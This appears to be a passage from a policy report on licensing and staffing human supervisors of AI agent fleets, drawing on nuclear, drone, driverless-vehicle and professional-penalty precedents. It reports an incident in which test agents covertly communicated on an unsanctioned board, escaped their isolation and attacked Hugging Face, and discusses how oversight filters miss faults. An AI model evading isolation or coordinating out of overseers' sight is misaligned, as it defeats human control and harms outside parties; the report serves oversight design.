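| Everything | 20,000 | 7.2 seconds | 20 |
| A random 2 percent | 400 | 6 minutes | 0.4 |
| The 400 that the filter flags | 400 | 6 minutes | 16 |

Reviewing the actions the filter flags is clearly the best use of supervisors' time. One flagged action in 25 is bad, which should also keep them more alert than a rate of one in 1,000 would. But the filter misses four bad actions a day, and supervisors who checked 100 unflagged actions a day would find a bad one only about every 50 days. The insurer would have to plant faults among the ordinary actions to learn what the filter misses.

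A supervisor's license would mean less under this arrangement. It could certify that she judges flagged cases well and can stop the fleet, but it couldn't certify the other 19,600 actions, which no human had read. The insurer's records should make this clear, and could fairly state that software released the claim under limits that a named person had set and tested.

That named person is probably the operations director or someone on his staff. If the law requires a license at all, there is a good case for licensing whoever sets the limits. FINRA's 2016 rule already requires this of people who design trading algorithms. The exam would have to cover how to test a filter, how large a sample to take, and when to stop an agent, and most of it would have little to do with reading claims.

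This arrangement would be illegal where the law requires a person to make the decision, as it does in several states for health insurance denials. The director could also start signing without reviewing, if a vendor writes the limits he signs. He would at least have time to read them, because he would sign only a few times a year.

### The July attack on Hugging Face

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another. METR, an independent evaluator that investigated afterwards, found that about 1,200 of them had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 joined the attack.

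A supervisor who read the agents' records one at a time might well have missed this. An agent in a hacking test is supposed to write attacks, so a page of attack code would look normal. Reading all 1,200 records at six minutes each would also have taken her 120 hours. The signs were in how the agents were connected. Agents that should have had no contact were exchanging messages, and hundreds of them were working on the same target, which was outside the test.

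Software can monitor all of that. It could alert her when an isolated agent first messages another, and block traffic to any address outside the test. She would then have to understand and believe the alert, and have the authority to stop every agent at once, including those that seemed to be doing nothing wrong.

The attack is also a problem for setting limits in advance, because the isolation was such a limit and it failed. Somebody has to keep testing that the limits hold. An exam could include this, for example by asking candidates to find a hidden channel between two agents in a fleet.

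### Measuring a defensible ratio

Setting a ratio such as one supervisor per 80 agents requires evidence of how many faults supervisors catch at different workloads. The exam trial in the previous section would compare two workloads, which is too few to set a ratio. Insurers could have supervisors work shifts at 60, 120, 240 and 480 decisions an hour, in random order, and plant faults in every shift. They would also count the sound decisions each supervisor refused. The regulator would choose the share of faults it wants caught, such as 80 percent. The safe workload would be the highest one at which supervisors still catch that share in the last hour of a shift.

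Measuring a catch rate of 80 percent to within five points takes about 250 planted faults at each workload. At ten faults a shift, that would take 25 shifts. But in a slow shift of 480 decisions, ten faults would be 2 percent, about 20 times the usual rate, and supervisors would catch a larger share than they normally do. At one planted fault per 1,000 decisions, the slowest workload would take about 520 shifts. Twenty insurers could finish these in about five weeks if each assigned one supervisor.

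These would be real shifts, which matters because most research on human oversight uses controlled studies with artificial tasks (*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, 2026).

The insurer then has to work out how many agents a supervisor can oversee from the number of decisions she can safely handle. If she can handle 60 decisions an hour and each agent sends her six, she can supervise ten agents. Supervising 80 would be safe only if each agent sent her no more than 0.75 decisions an hour, so the filter would have to settle seven out of every eight.

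A supervisor also needs some spare capacity. If she can review 60 items an hour and 50 arrive at random times, the average wait is about five minutes, according to a standard queueing formula. If 57 arrive, the average wait is 19 minutes, and she will be tempted to hurry. A regulator should therefore set the limit somewhat below the workload that the trial finds safe.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a similar limit for everyday use: a maximum review load per person for each level of risk. The firm would track how long requests wait, how many each reviewer approves per hour, how long reviewers spend on each request, and how many planted errors they catch. When the load exceeds the limit, the firm would have to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers.

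An inspector could check most of those figures in the logs. A rule based on reviews per hour and planted errors caught would also still work after the insurer changed models, while a fixed limit on the number of agents would not. If the new model sent twice as many decisions for review, the insurer would have to add people or slow its agents that same day.

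## Staffing rules for licensed operators of reactors, drones and driverless vehicles

Since the 1980s, US nuclear plants have had to keep a minimum number of licensed operators on shift. A plant with one running reactor must have at least four, and an inspector can check this by comparing the roster with the people in the building. Rules for drones and driverless vehicles also cover who must watch a machine that mostly runs itself, but they rely less on individual licenses and seldom set a minimum number of people.

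### How a reactor operator gets a license

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that regulates civilian reactors, licenses both operators and senior operators. Operators may work a reactor's controls, and senior operators may also direct other operators. The rules are in Part 55 of the government's online code (eCFR, *Operators' Licenses*).

The plant has to request the exam for a trainee and certify that it needs another operator and that the trainee has finished the plant's training. By then the trainee must have carried out at least five significant control actions, on the reactor or on a simulator of it. The written exam draws on 14 subjects, from reactor physics to emergency procedures, plus seven more for senior operators. In the operating test, the applicant walks through the plant and usually runs a simulated control room. The test samples 13 skills, including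 responding to alarms and working as part of a crew.

Plants may write the exams, subject to the NRC's approval, and grade the written part. But when the NRC introduced this arrangement, it continued to grade the simulator and walk-through tests itself because they best show how an applicant performs when something goes wrong (NRC, 1998).

Someone who fails must wait two months before reapplying, then six months, then two years each time. These waits are much longer than FINRA's.

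A reactor operator's license covers one plant and only the controls listed in the license. It expires after six years, or as soon as the holder stops working for that plant's owner. An operator who changes employers usually has to qualify again, although the NRC can waive the tests for someone with extensive recent experience at a comparable plant.

To stay active, a reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts every quarter. Anyone who falls short must spend 40 hours on shift under another operator's direction, including a full tour of the plant, before returning to the controls. By comparison, a stockbroker can be away for two years before FINRA requires a new exam.

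Operators also take a written requalification exam at least every two years and an operating test every year. Once a year they have to practice emergencies such as a loss of coolant or electrical power, which most of them will never see in a real control room. A claims supervisor could practice responding to a bad model update the same way.

### Counting the people on shift

The NRC published its staffing minimum in July 1983 in response to the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, according to the agency's guidance. The rule, section 50.54(m) of the reactor regulations, requires two senior operators and two operators for a single running reactor. Two reactors run from one control room need two senior operators and three operators, only one more person than a single reactor. Two reactors with separate control rooms need seven people.

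The rule also requires a senior operator in the control room and another licensed person at the controls while a reactor is running.

On November 28, 1994, the Shearon Harris plant in North Carolina broke this rule for about four minutes. Both operators on shift left the control room while the reactor was at power, leaving a senior operator with three unlicensed trainees. One trainee realized that no licensed operator was supervising him, and the senior operator paged an operator to come back. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 95-23* described the lapse to other plants.

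Having the required number of operators on shift doesn't guarantee that any of them are paying attention. In March 1987 the NRC shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. They were licensed, and the roster would have shown nothing wrong. The plant stayed closed for about two years.

Reactor owners can also easily afford the minimum. Filling four posts around the clock takes about 17 people, who would cost $3.4 million a year at $200,000 each. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that runs 90 percent of the time produces about 7.9 million megawatt-hours a year, worth roughly $390 million at $50 per megawatt-hour, so the crew costs less than 1 percent of revenue. A claims firm uses agents largely to save on staff, so it has far more reason to look for a way around a minimum.

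### How new reactors get smaller crews

The 1983 table covers at most three reactors and is based on the kind of plant that existed then. A company with a different design can ask for an exemption. Under NRC guidance, reviewers check whether the company's staffing plan and analyses justify a smaller crew. The NRC says it aims for a staffing level that fits the design, how the plant will run and the operators' workload.

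NuScale Power, which designs small reactors, planned to run up to 12 of them from one control room. In 2021 the NRC accepted a minimum of three licensed operators for all 12. NuScale had tested crews in a simulator with difficult combinations of failures in several reactors, and measured their workload and whether they acted in time. The design also helped, because the reactors can cool themselves without operator action in the accidents that the NRC requires designers to plan for.

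This resembles the workload trial proposed for insurers in the previous section, except that NuScale could test its crews on a design that would stay much the same for decades.

Part 53, a new set of rules that took effect this spring, makes such arrangements routine for advanced reactors. If a plant needs operators to act during an accident, the company proposes its own crew size, and eCFR's *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations* requires it to support that number with studies of how people work with the equipment. Once the NRC approves the plan, the plant has to follow it. Inspectors can still count the crew, but the required number now differs from plant to plant.

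Part 53 goes further for "self-reliant" plants, whose safety doesn't depend on human action, as Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026) explains. Their operators don't apply for individual licenses because a general license, described in eCFR's *Generally licensed reactor operators*, covers them all. The company trains and examines them under an NRC-approved program and reports their names to the agency every year, according to CustomsMobile's *Facility licensee requirements related to generally licensed reactor operators*. The license stops covering operators when they leave the job.

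Even these plants need enough qualified people to monitor the reactors continually, and those people must be able to shut a reactor down immediately from wherever they are working.

The travel insurer might argue that agents that can only pay small claims are self-reliant too, and that their supervisors need no individual license. The NRC decides whether a reactor is self-reliant when it licenses the plant, and much of the evidence is about physics. The insurer's evidence would be test results, which apply only to the current model.

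More changes are coming. The NRC's *Advanced Reactor Operator Licensing* (2026) lists remote and autonomous operation and alternatives to the 1983 minimum among its issues. In September the agency proposed more flexibility in licensing control-room staff at both existing and new plants, according to *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026). The proposal was evidently still pending in late October, because *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (gHale, 2026) describes a rule about test data as the first major reactor change finalized under the executive order behind the overhaul.

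### Drones

Anyone who flies a small drone for business in the US needs an individual license, under rules known as Part 107. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires applicants to be at least 16 and to score 70 percent on a 60-question multiple-choice test on subjects such as airspace and weather, but it doesn't test whether they can fly.

Part 107 also forbids one person to pilot more than one drone at a time, but the FAA grants waivers that let a single pilot run a light show with hundreds of drones.

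Delivery companies need to fly many drones at once, far out of anyone's sight. In August 2025 the FAA proposed rules for such flights, called Part 108, that would make the company mainly responsible for them. The company would need a permit or, for riskier work, a certificate. It would appoint an operations supervisor to answer for the whole operation and flight coordinators to watch the flights and step in when necessary. The supervisor and coordinators would need government security vetting but not a pilot's license or an FAA exam.

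The FAA reasoned that these drones largely fly themselves, so piloting skill matters less than the company's procedures. Its proposal capped the size of a company's fleet (100 active aircraft for a package-delivery permit) but not the number of aircraft per coordinator. An inspector could check the fleet cap, but a company with 100 drones and one exhausted coordinator would comply with it. The inspector would have to show that the company's procedures were inadequate, which is about as hard as proving that a brokerage's supervisory system isn't reasonably designed.

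### Driverless vehicles in Germany and China

Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving allows vehicles without a driver in approved areas if a "technical supervisor" is responsible for them. The supervisor must be a person who can switch off the driving system remotely and approve maneuvers that the vehicle can't decide on alone. If a fallen tree blocks the lane, for instance, the vehicle may stop and suggest a way around it. The supervisor doesn't have to watch constantly, because the vehicle must be able to detect its own limits and stop safely without help.

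The regulation that followed in 2022 required a degree or a state technician's certificate in a field such as mechanical, automotive or electrical engineering, along with training from the manufacturer and a license to drive that type of vehicle. It did not create a state exam for the job.

The law sets no maximum number of vehicles per supervisor, and lawyers generally read it as allowing one supervisor to be responsible for several. The lack of a limit may work against the requirement to hire engineers, because engineers are expensive and companies therefore have a reason to give each one more vehicles.

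In December 2023, China's Ministry of Transport issued trial guidance that lets fully driverless taxis use remote safety staff in designated areas if the city government consents and there is at least one staff member for every three vehicles. An inspector can count taxis much more easily than AI agents, because one agent can split into several.

But a staffing ratio that works on an average day can fail when many vehicles need help at once. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights across much of the city. Driverless taxis run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, could treat dark lights as four-way stops, but they sometimes requested confirmation from remote staff. So many requests arrived at once that the answers came late, and some taxis blocked streets while they waited. The insurer's agents would probably also need help at the same time, since they all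 run on the same model. If a storm produced a type of claim that the model had trouble processing, all 80 agents could send the supervisor questions within the same few minutes.

### What a count of operators depends on

FINRA's two-principal minimum is a poor measure of how closely a large brokerage is supervised. A count of reactor operators is a better one, because each operator has a fixed post, knows the reactor, has passed a realistic test on it, works a logged shift, and can shut it down. A fleet of AI agents meets some of these conditions more easily than a reactor does, but barely meets others.

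A reactor operator's post is a physical location, so it is easy to see when nobody is there. The phrase "at the controls" has had a regulatory meaning since at least the NRC's *Guidance on Being Operator at the Controls of a Nuclear Power Plant* (1976). A claims supervisor can work from home while the AI agents she oversees run in a data center, and her firm can add 40 more agents to her queue while she is at lunch. A staffing rule would have to define her post as a login session with a list of agents attached to it.

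The condition about the machine is the hardest to meet. Section 50.59 (eCFR) lets a plant change equipment or procedures without asking the NRC unless the change would have effects such as "more than a minimal increase" in how often an accident happens or the possibility of a new type of accident. The plant can apply this test because its safety report describes the accidents that engineers have analyzed. Nobody has such a list for claims agents, and the supervisor could come back from a weekend off to a model she has never worked with.

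In July the NRC proposed loosening even the nuclear rule. Plants could use numerical risk estimates to show that a change is small, and some could change their methods of analysis without review, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026).

Realistic tests are easier to build for people who supervise AI agents than for reactor operators. A nuclear plant has to build a simulator, keep testing it against the real reactor and, if trainees use it for their required control actions, model the most recent load of fuel. An insurer only has to copy its own software, and the copy matches the real system as long as it runs the same model, instructions and tools. Rare failures, however, are harder to reproduce for agents. Engineers know roughly what a loss of coolant looks like, but an examiner would have struggled to write a scenario like the Hugging Face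 attack before it happened.

Shifts are also easier to log because the software already records who signed in and how long they had each claim open, whereas a reactor's records can't show whether an operator looked at a gauge.

Stopping a reactor means inserting the control rods to end the chain reaction and then keeping the core cool. A driverless vehicle in Germany stops by pulling over. Stopping an AI agent is less clearly defined because it can leave work half done, for example if the agent has canceled a stranded customer's hotel and not yet booked another. The insurer would have to define a safe stopping point for each kind of task and make sure that stopping an agent also stopped any others it had started.

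The person also has to be free to use the power. According to the eCFR, Part 53 lets a plant vary its output with grid demand only if an operator or an automatic system can immediately refuse an unsafe demand. The insurer's equivalent would be a supervisor who can turn away work without asking the operations director when her queue is full.

### Writing the conditions into a rule for agents

Supporters of licensing can reply that a regulator could write all of this into a rule. For the travel insurer it might say:

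1. Every agent belongs to a named supervisor's session. If no licensed supervisor is signed in, the agents finish the step they are on and pause.
2. A license names the kind of work that the agents do. Before supervising a new model, or agents with new powers, the holder completes a short session on a copy of the system.
3. Every supervisor takes a yearly test on the system she uses, and the regulator grades it.
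4. A supervisor who works fewer than seven shifts in a quarter returns under a colleague's direction.
5. Any supervisor on duty can stop all of her agents at once. The insurer proves this every quarter, and a manager who restarts them records the reason.
6. The minimum staff depends on the number of decisions that need review, with a reserve for nights when every agent asks for help.

An inspector could check almost all of the rule in the logs. Software could also enforce the first provision automatically, which is not possible with any reactor rule. At Shearon Harris, for example, the reactor kept running when both operators left.

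If the insurer changed its model eight times a year and each change required a four-hour session, its 21 supervisors would spend 672 hours a year in these sessions. At $75 an hour, that would cost about $50,000, or 1.6 percent of their pay, which looks bearable. Frequent small changes to instructions would be a bigger problem. The regulator would have to exempt most of them, and the insurer could then be tempted to call every change small.

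A license for a single system is also harder to take to another employer, which weakens the argument that a license helps supervisors refuse orders. A reactor operator loses her license when she leaves the job, but she still has bargaining power because training her replacement takes well over a year. Training a replacement for a claims supervisor might take weeks. A regulator could split the license into a portable part, covering insurance law and sampling, and an endorsement for each employer's system. The NRC once gave a separate exam on the basics common to all plants but has since merged it into each plant's own exam, according to *The Future of Operator Licensing* (NRC, 2026).

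Inspection would be the largest difficulty. The US has fewer than 100 commercial reactors, and the NRC stations its own inspectors at every plant. Thousands of companies may soon run fleets of agents, and no regulator could put an inspector in each one. A regulator could instead collect logs automatically and visit the companies whose figures look odd. It could also apply the full provisions only to the fleets that can do the most damage, such as those that control parts of a power grid or move large sums. It would then have to decide which fleets those are, and companies would have an incentive to argue that theirs was self-reliant.

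## What personal penalties do to supervisors

With so few inspectors, a licensing system would depend on supervisors being careful when nobody is checking. The threat of a personal penalty might make them careful, or it might only settle in advance who takes the blame. Auditors, brokers and lawyers have worked under such threats for years, and some decent evidence shows how they respond.

### Auditors who sign their names

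For financial years ending in April 2009 or later, UK law requires the lead partner on a company's outside audit to sign the audit report personally. Carcello and Li (2013) compared audits of the same UK companies in the year before and the year after the rule took effect, using companies in the US and other European countries as a comparison group. After the change, the UK companies' accounts contained fewer unexplained adjustments to profits, and auditors more often issued qualified reports, which state a reservation about the accounts. Audits also became more expensive.

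The US adopted a weaker rule. In 2009 its audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, suggested requiring partners to sign audit reports. The big accounting firms objected that partners already cared about their reputations and would face more lawsuits. The board eventually settled for naming the partner in a separate form on its website, which can appear up to 35 days after the company files the audit report.

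*Audit partner identification and characteristics* (Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash, 2019) found that audit quality and fees both rose in the first year of the form. *What's in a Name?* (Cunningham, Li and colleagues, 2019) tested whether the form had caused this by comparing newly named partners with two other groups. One group audited large companies that had already named their partner at the annual shareholders' meeting. The other had signed their reports in the months just before the rule took effect. The study used nine indirect measures of audit quality, such as statistical signs of earnings manipulation. On eight of the nine, newly named partners showed no clear improvement over the comparison groups. The data rule out large effects on those eight, but not small ones. Fees rose by about 4 percent relative to the first group but not measurably relative to the second.

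Li worked on both the UK and the US study, so the different results don't come from opposing groups of researchers. One possible explanation is that signing a report feels more serious than appearing in a database, although a study of the Netherlands, which also made partners sign, found no substantial change. Another is that American partners already faced lawsuits and sanctions, so publishing their names added little.

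The night supervisor at the travel insurer is much less exposed than an American audit partner, since nobody outside the company knows who she is. Making her personally accountable might therefore have more effect on her than it does on the partner. But the partner has a staff and weeks to do the work, while the supervisor has seven and a half seconds per decision. Signing every approval would only add a click. It would make more sense for her to sign one statement at the end of each shift, saying how many claims she read and how many went out unread. She would know whether it was true, and checking the logs would reveal a false one.

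### Brokers who stay in business

FINRA can suspend or bar brokers, and employers can fire them. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2016) followed about 1.2 million US brokers and advisers from 2005 to 2015 to see what happened after misconduct, which included criminal and regulatory offenses and customer complaints resolved in the customer's favor. One adviser in 13 had such a record.

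About half of the advisers who committed misconduct had left their firm by the following year, compared with 19 percent of the others. But 44 percent of those who lost their jobs found another one in the industry within a year. So out of every 100 advisers with new misconduct, about 50 stayed at their firm and another 22 had joined a competitor within a year.

The 22 moved to firms that tended to pay less, employed more people with misconduct records, and were less likely to fire anyone for new misconduct. Between a quarter and a third of the advisers with records were repeat offenders, and past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit misconduct.

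All of this happened while the records were public on BrokerCheck. Egan and his co-authors suspect that some firms depend on customers who don't check, since misconduct was more common at firms that served ordinary households and in counties with older and less educated residents. The insurer's customers couldn't check at all, because they never learn the supervisor's name. Publishing supervisors' records would therefore do little by itself. Unless the regulator also suspended people, an insurer that wanted fast approvals could hire the supervisors that other insurers had fired.

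Advisers were also more than twice as likely to commit misconduct at firms whose executives had misconduct records. That is only a correlation, but a regulator with few inspectors could reasonably start with the executives.

### Lawyers who filed invented cases

Lawyers who cite AI-invented cases in court filings are the closest thing to a current experiment with licensed supervisors. They have passed an exam, can lose their license, and must check what they sign. Looking up a citation takes about a minute with free tools, and the opposing lawyer has a strong incentive to look for mistakes. If personal penalties make people check AI's work, they should work on these lawyers.

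Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on invented material. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026), an interview with him published on November 23, reports that it held 2,334 cases. Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026). As of October 12, Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, had counted four US cases involving lawyers from 2023, 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from 2026.

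In February the Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, complained that the problem "shows no sign of abating" despite news stories, training sessions and judges' warnings. Charlotin has since logged fewer cases each quarter, with 462 worldwide in the first quarter of this year, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. The latest figures will probably grow, because the database's total rose by 150 in the six weeks before the interview appeared and some of those cases must have been older. Charlotin attributes the decline, if it is real, mostly to better AI tools.

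The penalties have been modest. Of the 587 US cases involving lawyers that Vaquill counted, 116 led to a professional sanction and 158 to a payment. The median payment was $3,000 and the largest was $110,204. Langham (2026), writing for Maryland's bar association, counts all US cases, including those of people without lawyers. In 2025 there were 524 cases, 97 monetary sanctions and 59 disciplinary referrals. From January to late July 2026 there were 668 cases, 58 monetary sanctions and 21 referrals. Some 2026 penalties may still be coming, but courts don't seem to have become harsher as the cases multiplied.

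A few lawyers paid much more than the median or temporarily lost the right to practice. Colorado suspended one for a year and a day, of which he had to serve 90 days, after he blamed an intern for the fake cases. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York judge ordered another to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had discovered his false citations. Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026) reports that Ontario's legal regulator won that amount from a lawyer. By contrast, UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes an appeals court that only reminded a creditor's lawyer to take care, though one judge wanted sanctions.

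#### What the count can show

A rising count of cases shows that a license, a signature and the threat of a fine don't eliminate unchecked AI work, even when checking is quick and an opposing lawyer is looking for errors. It doesn't show whether penalties deter anyone, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers wrote with AI. In a survey that Hicks cites, 96 percent of summer associates at law firms said they used AI at work, up from 80 percent a year earlier. If AI-assisted briefs grew tenfold while cases grew fivefold, the error rate halved.

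The database also covers only what judges noticed and wrote about, and Charlotin says in *AI Hallucination Cases* that it does not track all fake citations. Courts have probably got better at spotting them, which would raise the count even if lawyers' behavior stayed the same. The count could also fall without any change in lawyers' behavior, because AI now makes mistakes that are harder to see, such as citing a real decision that another court has set aside, and judges could miss many of those.

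The timing casts doubt on how well penalties work. Judges publicly fined lawyers for nearly three years while cases multiplied, and the decline began when the software improved. Perhaps there would have been even more cases without the fines.

A rough calculation suggests why fines might not work well. Suppose that checking 20 citations takes 40 minutes, worth $200 of a lawyer's time. If the lawyer cares only about money, a $3,000 fine makes checking worthwhile only if an unchecked brief has at least a 7 percent chance of leading to a fine. A brief might have carried that much risk when AI tools often invented cases. As the tools improve, the risk falls and so does the reason to check, although a lawyer who fears for her reputation would keep checking for longer. The insurer's supervisor would also have less reason to check each time her agents improved.

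Courts have tied the penalty to what the lawyer did after someone found the error. In the February case, the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 and said it would probably have imposed less if she had been more forthcoming. A regulator of agent supervisors could likewise be lenient with a supervisor who reports her own bad approvals before a customer complains. The insurer could then reopen the claims while the customers still need the money.

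### Firms and last-minute signers

Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* reports that a lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee filed a brief with false quotations. The court made him pay $2,500 himself and spared the firm, which had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. That is sensible if the firm had given him time to check the brief. If it hadn't, the same reasoning would let any firm protect itself with a policy and a day of training.

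The other case, in Delaware, involved a nominal sign-off. A federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over a brief that cited authorities invented by AI, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. The third was local counsel, who said he had received the filing at the last minute and took responsibility anyway, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The judge seems to have been lenient partly because the lawyer had little time to review the filing. The night supervisor could make the same argument about every decision in her queue. If regulators accepted it, they could never penalize her, but if they always rejected it, they would be punishing her for the insurer's staffing.

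Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Filings Show Lawyers Must Do More Than Check Citations* describes lawyers signing documents that a bot wrote and that reflect none of their own judgment. A court can search for a fake case, but proving that a lawyer contributed nothing is much harder. Approval times in the logs would make it easier to catch supervisors of agents who do the same.

### TSB, Uber and SolarWinds

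A few individuals have faced penalties for failures in technology that they ran or watched:

| Person | What went wrong | Outcome for the person | Outcome for the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlos Abarca, chief information officer of the UK bank TSB | A 2018 move to a new IT platform locked customers out of their accounts | £81,620 fine in 2023 | £48.65 million in fines |
| Rafaela Vasquez, safety driver in an Uber test car | The car killed a pedestrian in 2018 | Three years' probation for endangerment | No criminal charges |
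| Joe Sullivan, Uber's security chief | Uber hid a 2016 theft of data on 57 million people | Three years' probation for obstruction and concealing a felony | $148 million settlement with the states |
| Timothy Brown, security chief at the software company SolarWinds | Hackers got into its customers' systems through a SolarWinds update | SEC suit, dropped in 2025 | Same suit, dropped |

The TSB case is the best example for supporters of personal penalties. The bank had hired a sister company to build and run the platform, and Abarca accepted the company's written assurance that it was ready without adequately checking whether its suppliers were. The Prudential Regulation Authority decided that he had failed the "reasonable steps" test for senior managers. He had months to ask about the suppliers and was senior enough to press for a delay. His fine came five years after the failure and was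 small next to the bank's, but he could have avoided it by doing his job differently.

In the Uber case, Vasquez was streaming a television show on her phone when the car hit Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that Vasquez's distraction was the immediate cause. They also found that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, and that Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while the computer was driving. Uber had also cut the crew from two people to one, and its managers rarely reviewed the cabin video that would have shown drivers on their phones. A prosecutor found no basis for charging the company, but Vasquez was charged and pleaded guilty in 2023.

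The Uber test driver was clearly at fault, since she could have watched the road. But Uber had left her alone for long, dull stretches to monitor a car that usually drove itself correctly, and decades of research on vigilance predict that attention will lapse under those conditions. Prosecuting her did not change the working conditions, and Uber's decision to go back to two people in each test car probably made more difference.

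The two security chiefs had more authority than Vasquez, and both were accused of more than failing to prevent a hack. Sullivan's team paid the hackers $100,000 and had them sign nondisclosure agreements while federal regulators were already investigating Uber over an earlier breach. A jury convicted him in 2022, and an appeals court upheld the verdict in 2025. The SEC accused Brown and SolarWinds of misleading investors about the company's security. A judge dismissed most of the case in 2024, and the SEC dropped the rest in November 2025, two years after suing.

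Security chiefs can learn from Sullivan's conviction not to hide a breach, a rule they can all follow. The suit against Brown gave them no such clear rule, and two years as a defendant is a heavy penalty even for someone who wins. A sensible security chief might respond by putting less in writing, when regulators want more. Supervisors might likewise stop flagging strange behavior by agents if a flag could later be used to show that they had known about it.

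### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, calls a person in Vasquez's position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame, even if they had little control over what happened, and this protects the system and the company behind it.

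One of her examples is the accident at Three Mile Island. A light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent a signal to close a valve, but the valve had stuck open. Many accounts blamed the operators, who had acted on what the panel seemed to show. Another example is the 2009 crash of Air France 447. The autopilot switched off over the Atlantic when the plane's speed sensors iced up, and pilots who seldom flew by hand at that height had to take over in a difficult situation.

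The night supervisor fits the idea better than Vasquez, who could have prevented the death by paying attention. Suppose one decision in 1,000 is seriously wrong, and the supervisor has time to read only one in eight but pays perfect attention to those. In an eight-hour shift she gets 3,840 decisions, about four of them seriously wrong, and she misses three or four of those. Over 220 shifts, that is about 740 wrong approvals. A regulator that punished her for each one would be punishing her for getting more decisions than she can read.

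Elish's idea leaves room for holding operators liable, but it suggests asking two questions before punishing an operator: what could this person have done differently in the time available, and who set that time? In the claims supervisor's case, the operations director set it.

Licensing could make supervisors either less or more likely to be blamed unfairly. A license with written duties would let a supervisor show that she had met them. But a public register of responsible people also makes the nearest human easier to find, and a tribunal may not look for anyone else who was responsible.

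### When a supervisor objects

A supervisor who relies on her license to refuse an order could still lose her job. Employers rarely give "refused an unsafe workload" as the reason for a dismissal and can usually find another, such as low productivity or a breach of policy.

A dispute at OpenAI shows how hard it can be for outsiders to tell the real reason for a penalty. On October 9 the company said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and gave no further details, according to Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

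The researchers accuse OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, the evaluator it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and that talking to METR was his job. According to a letter the three posted, Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. The three feared that messages about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

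*OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) concludes that AI labs alone decide, for now, what the public learns about their safety incidents. That is a little too strong, since METR published a detailed report on the attack in August, though OpenAI had chosen to give METR access.

The public can't check either OpenAI's account or the researchers'. A professional body could have written rules beforehand on what a safety researcher may tell an outside evaluator. Then either OpenAI could have pointed to a rule the three researchers had broken, or they could have shown that they followed the rules. The body could also have required OpenAI to file its reasons for their departure, as a brokerage does when a broker leaves, and let the researchers contest those reasons before a panel that could read the disputed messages in confidence.

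A licensing body probably couldn't have saved the OpenAI researchers' jobs, because American employers can dismiss most staff without giving a reason. It might even have sided with OpenAI, because professions enforce confidentiality. A lawyer who leaks a client's secrets, for example, can be disbarred. If the researchers had held licenses, OpenAI could have filed a complaint against them, and a less scrupulous company might threaten to file one just to keep people quiet.

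The NRC forbids nuclear plants to punish workers for raising safety concerns and can fine a plant that does. Workers can also ask the Labor Department to order their reinstatement with back pay. These protections cover a welder as well as a licensed senior operator. A similar rule for companies that run fleets of agents would protect the night supervisor, the engineer who tested the agents and the clerk who noticed the odd rejections. It would probably do more for people who object than a license would, and a legislature could pass it without creating an exam.

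### Powers that make a penalty fair

Suppose a regulator can suspend the travel insurer's supervisor for a month if she approves claims without reading them. Whether that penalty is reasonable depends on what else she can do when she has 420 unread decisions at 3 a.m.

The supervisor first needs software that lets her mark a decision as unreviewed, and the insurer should have no right to discipline her for doing so. Otherwise the threat of suspension only makes her choose between being suspended and being disciplined by the insurer, and the insurer's discipline will usually come sooner.

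The supervisor also has to be able to slow the agents down, because 420 unread decisions an hour would leave 3,360 customers waiting after eight hours. If she could pause the less urgent agents herself, or call in a colleague at the insurer's expense, the insurer would bear the cost of the workload it set. Without that power, frightened supervisors would hold or refuse every doubtful decision, and customers would face delays.

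For the claims she does read, the supervisor needs the documents the agent had and the results of the latest tests of the model. It would be unfair to punish her for missing a fault that the engineers knew about but hadn't mentioned. She should also be able to get copies of her logs after she leaves, since they may be her only defense if the insurer blames her.

Finally, the supervisor needs someone outside the company to whom she can report a manager who overrules her or restarts agents she has stopped, and she needs the same protection nuclear workers have when they make such reports.

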